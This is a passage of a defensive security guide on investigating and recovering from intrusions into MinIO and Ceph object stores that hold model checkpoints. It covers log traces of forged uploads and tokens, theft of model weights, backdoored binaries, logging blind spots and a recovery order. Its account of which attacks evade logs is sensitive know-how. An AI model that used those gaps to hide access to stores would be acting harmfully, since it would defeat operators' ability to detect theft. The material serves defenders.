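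Ceph stores its bucket logs in the same storage system as the data. Object Lock on the log bucket stops somebody with a stolen S3 key from deleting entries, but it doesn't stop an intruder on the storage machines, so the entries also need to be copied to a separate system. New entries take about five minutes to appear in the log bucket by default, and sometimes longer for a bucket that gets few requests. Running `radosgw-admin bucket logging flush` makes them appear immediately.

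Bucket notifications, which administrators use to start other programs when a file arrives, are a poor substitute for either log. The replication-header flaw in MinIO's code let clients suppress them.

### Traces by kind of attack

| Attack | Where to look | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to internal addresses | proxy log, firewall records | anything under `/minio/` other than health checks, from a machine outside the cluster |
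| Writes without a valid signature | audit log with headers | an unsigned-trailer upload whose signature is missing or wrong |
| Forged login tokens | audit log, identity provider's log | HS256 or `none` as the method, or a store login that the provider has no record of |
| New service accounts | audit log, list of accounts | a key that nobody requested, or one that a restricted key created |
| Changed bucket policies | audit log, saved copy of the policies | a new grant to everyone, or replication to an unknown server |
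| Mass reads of checkpoints | audit log, network traffic | far more data sent to one key than usual |
| Altered server program | the machine itself, outgoing connections | a wrong hash, or a shell that the storage server started |

The audit log may not include requests between servers, because it mainly records S3 and administration operations. Proxy and firewall logs are better evidence for the first row. On an unpatched store, a single successful request to the bootstrap address from outside the cluster is enough reason to treat the root key as stolen.

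Boto3 makes unsigned-trailer uploads by default, so the upload mode alone doesn't prove that an upload was forged. An investigator can often identify a forged upload by recomputing its signature. The audit entry contains the path, query parameters, headers and list of signed headers, and the operation's name gives the HTTP method. In this mode, a fixed string replaces the body hash, so the only other thing the investigator needs is the account's old secret key. Administrators therefore need to keep a sealed copy of each secret key they replace until the investigation ends. The investigator should first test the method on an upload known to be genuine, because a proxy may have changed a header in transit.

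The query-string bypass is easier to spot because its log entries show a combination that few legitimate clients produce: no `Authorization` header, an access key in the query string, and the unsigned-trailer mode.

Investigators can look for forged logins by checking the first part of the token, which names the signing method. But MinIO's sample audit entry has no request body, so a token sent in the body would be missing. Comparing the store's records with the identity provider's works whether or not the token was logged. If the store issued a key to the evaluator at 03:10 and the identity provider has no matching login, the token was probably forged. For Kubernetes tokens, investigators need to compare the store's records with the cluster's instead.

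How easily mass reads can be detected depends on the normal read volume. Suppose the evaluator downloads the weights of all eight checkpoints that a 70-billion-parameter run produces each day, or 1.12 TB. A thief who uses the evaluator's key to copy a week's weights downloads 7.84 TB, seven times the usual daily amount. Copying only the newest checkpoint adds 140 GB, or 12.5%, which could easily be a repeated evaluation. Source addresses and repeated downloads of the same file are more useful than volume for detecting this smaller theft.

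Antivirus software is little help with an altered server program. Paganini (2023), in *Publicly available Evil_MinIO exploit used in attacks on MinIO Storage Systems*, passes on Security Joes' finding that no signature-based scanner detected the backdoored file even a month after its first report. The attack also left none of the usual malicious scripts on the disk. An administrator can instead hash the program that is actually running and compare the result with the maker's published hash:

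```
sha256sum "/proc/$(pidof minio)/exe"
```

If the intruder had full control of the machine, the machine's own tools may produce false results, so the comparison has to be done on another computer, using a copy of the disk. For containers, a correct image digest doesn't show that the running program is unaltered, because an update inside a running container changes the program without changing the image. Recreating the container would remove both the altered program and the evidence.

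### Attacks that leave no reliable trace

If an attacker compromises the training job and uses its key from the same machine, the store's logs can't distinguish the attacker's requests from the job's own.

Reads that bypass the S3 interface don't appear in the S3 request logs. An intruder with the internal credential can fetch files through MinIO's internode functions, and one with a suitable Cephx key can read Ceph's storage without going through RGW, its S3 gateway. Copying a drive or a backup tape leaves nothing in the store's logs.

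Logged source addresses are often wrong. MinIO's code took them from headers that clients could forge. By default, Ceph logs the address that connects to it, which is always the proxy's address when Ceph is behind a proxy. An administrator can configure Ceph to read `X-Forwarded-For` instead, but then anyone who bypasses the proxy can forge the address. The proxy's own connection log is the reliable record.

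A genuine address can also be misleading. SN-2026-014, a flaw that SILO fixed in September 2026, let someone without an account make MinIO's web console fetch more than shared downloads. These requests would probably appear to come from the console, which often runs on a storage server.

### Exploitation other than the 2023 leak

CISA's KEV catalogue lists one other MinIO flaw, CVE-2023-28434, which involves browser uploads. According to GCVE's *CVE-2023-28434* (2023), CISA added it on 19 September 2023 and marked its use in ransomware as unknown. That was 15 days after Security Joes published its account of the Evil_MinIO intrusion, so the listing is probably based on that one intrusion.

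stack.watch's *Minio Minio*, which covers flaws up to May 2026, lists only these two as known to be exploited. YMS360's *Full CISA KEV catalog* reproduces the 50 entries added between 18 August and 18 September 2026, and none is for an object store. Neither list covers all of the summer or anything after 18 September, so an administrator should search the live catalogue for later additions. No known threat report describes an attack that used the MinIO, Ceph or RustFS flaws of 2024 to 2026.

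Attackers have been exploiting other software that AI teams run beside their stores. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reported that they were stealing credentials through a flaw that let them make the MLflow server send requests to internal addresses and return the replies. An MLflow server often has a key to the object store, and an attacker who steals that key doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the store. The September copy of the catalogue also includes the LiteLLM gateway and four flaws in Artifactory, a server for software packages.

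The lack of reports is reasonable evidence against mass attacks on the newer flaws. GreyNoise's sensors picked up attacks exploiting the 2023 leak within about a week. Similar scanning that used the forged-signature flaws with the name `minioadmin` would probably have reached somebody's sensors too.

A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities is poor evidence about any particular store. CISA (2026) adds flaws "based on evidence of active exploitation", and most stores have no audit log that could supply such evidence. CISA also assesses new flaws separately, but often too early to reveal much. GCVE shows that CISA recorded no exploitation of the memory-exhaustion flaw on 9 April 2026, one day after its disclosure. Wiz likewise found no exploitation of the archive-upload flaw as of its disclosure.

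Confirming that a flaw has been exploited can take years. On 27 August 2026, CISA added a 2023 flaw in ownCloud, a self-hosted file server, to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw let attackers read or delete a user's files if they knew the username and the user had no signing key. MinIO's upload bypasses similarly required only an account name, and they have been public for less than eight months.

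### The order of recovery

If an intruder had only the trainer's key, the administrator should disable that key immediately, look for keys derived from it and check `run-a`. A stolen root key or a compromised server requires the full procedure, because either lets the intruder replace the server program.

1. Isolate the store. Block clients and outgoing connections but leave the machines on, since a backdoor may exist only in memory. Running jobs should save to local disks.
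2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, account list, settings, running program and, if possible, the memory and system disk of each suspect server. Suspend the rules that delete old checkpoints, and extend locks that are about to expire, or the last clean version may disappear during the investigation.
3. Reinstall the servers from a build that somebody has verified on another machine. The server's own update command isn't safe for this.
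4. Replace the root key, both the name and the password.
5. Revoke all service accounts and temporary keys, and check every server and site, since deleted keys have come back before.
6. Replace every other secret that the server's environment or files contained.
7. Review user policies, bucket policies, replication, login providers and log receivers.
8. Compare the checkpoints with their signed digests, then reconnect the clients.

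Evidence must be collected before reinstallation because reinstalling destroys it. The new root key should be created only after the clean program is installed, because a backdoored server would leak the key to the intruder. Steps 4 to 7 can overlap as long as the store stays isolated, but all of them must be finished before it reopens, because an intruder who still has one administrator key could undo the other steps.

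Reinstalling MinIO does not remove accounts or policies the intruder created, because MinIO keeps them on the data drives. Importing a saved set of accounts can also re-enable stolen keys on servers without the SN-2026-025 fix. If only a few runs matter, it is cleaner to build an empty cluster, create new accounts and copy over the checkpoints that pass the digest check.

### A 2022 cluster that was upgraded but kept its keys

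Suppose a company ran four MinIO servers on a release from December 2022, with port 9000 open to the internet. On 5 June 2023 it upgraded to that month's release and kept the same root key. The upgrade closed the bootstrap leak, but attackers had already been using it across the internet for about ten weeks.

Nothing in the upgrade cancelled a stolen key. The owner has to assume the following:

| What an intruder may have | How | What to do now |
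|---|---|---|
| Root access key and password | the bootstrap leak | replace both |
| Login provider's client secret, directory password, log receiver's token | the same leak, if they were in MinIO's variables | replace each one in the system that issued it |
| Every other account's keys | root can export the accounts | delete and reissue them |
| TLS private key, Kubernetes tokens | root can replace the program or read files through the internode flaw | reissue them |
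| Every checkpoint stored since the exposure began | root can read everything | treat the models as copied |
| The ability to alter any of those checkpoints | root can write everything | compare digests before loading |

A leaked log token would let the intruder send false entries to the receiver. The owner can't simply replace a leaked static encryption key, so moving to a new cluster is probably the safest response.

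Changing only the root password in June 2023 would not have been enough either, because the new release still had the unsigned-trailer and forged-login flaws. An intruder could have exploited them with the old root access key or a leaked client secret.

The company probably no longer has logs from 2023, and a clean log from 2026 is little evidence of what happened then. If it has no digests from before the exposure, it can compare old checkpoints with offline copies or files left on training machines. It should load any checkpoint it can't verify only on an isolated machine, and preferably not use it as the starting point for a new model.

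Internet scanners could not reach a cluster that was open only to internal machines, but an intruder already on that network could. Its owner could reasonably record the models as possibly exposed instead of assuming they were stolen. The owner should replace the keys either way, because that takes a few days' work at most and a stolen root key works until it is replaced.
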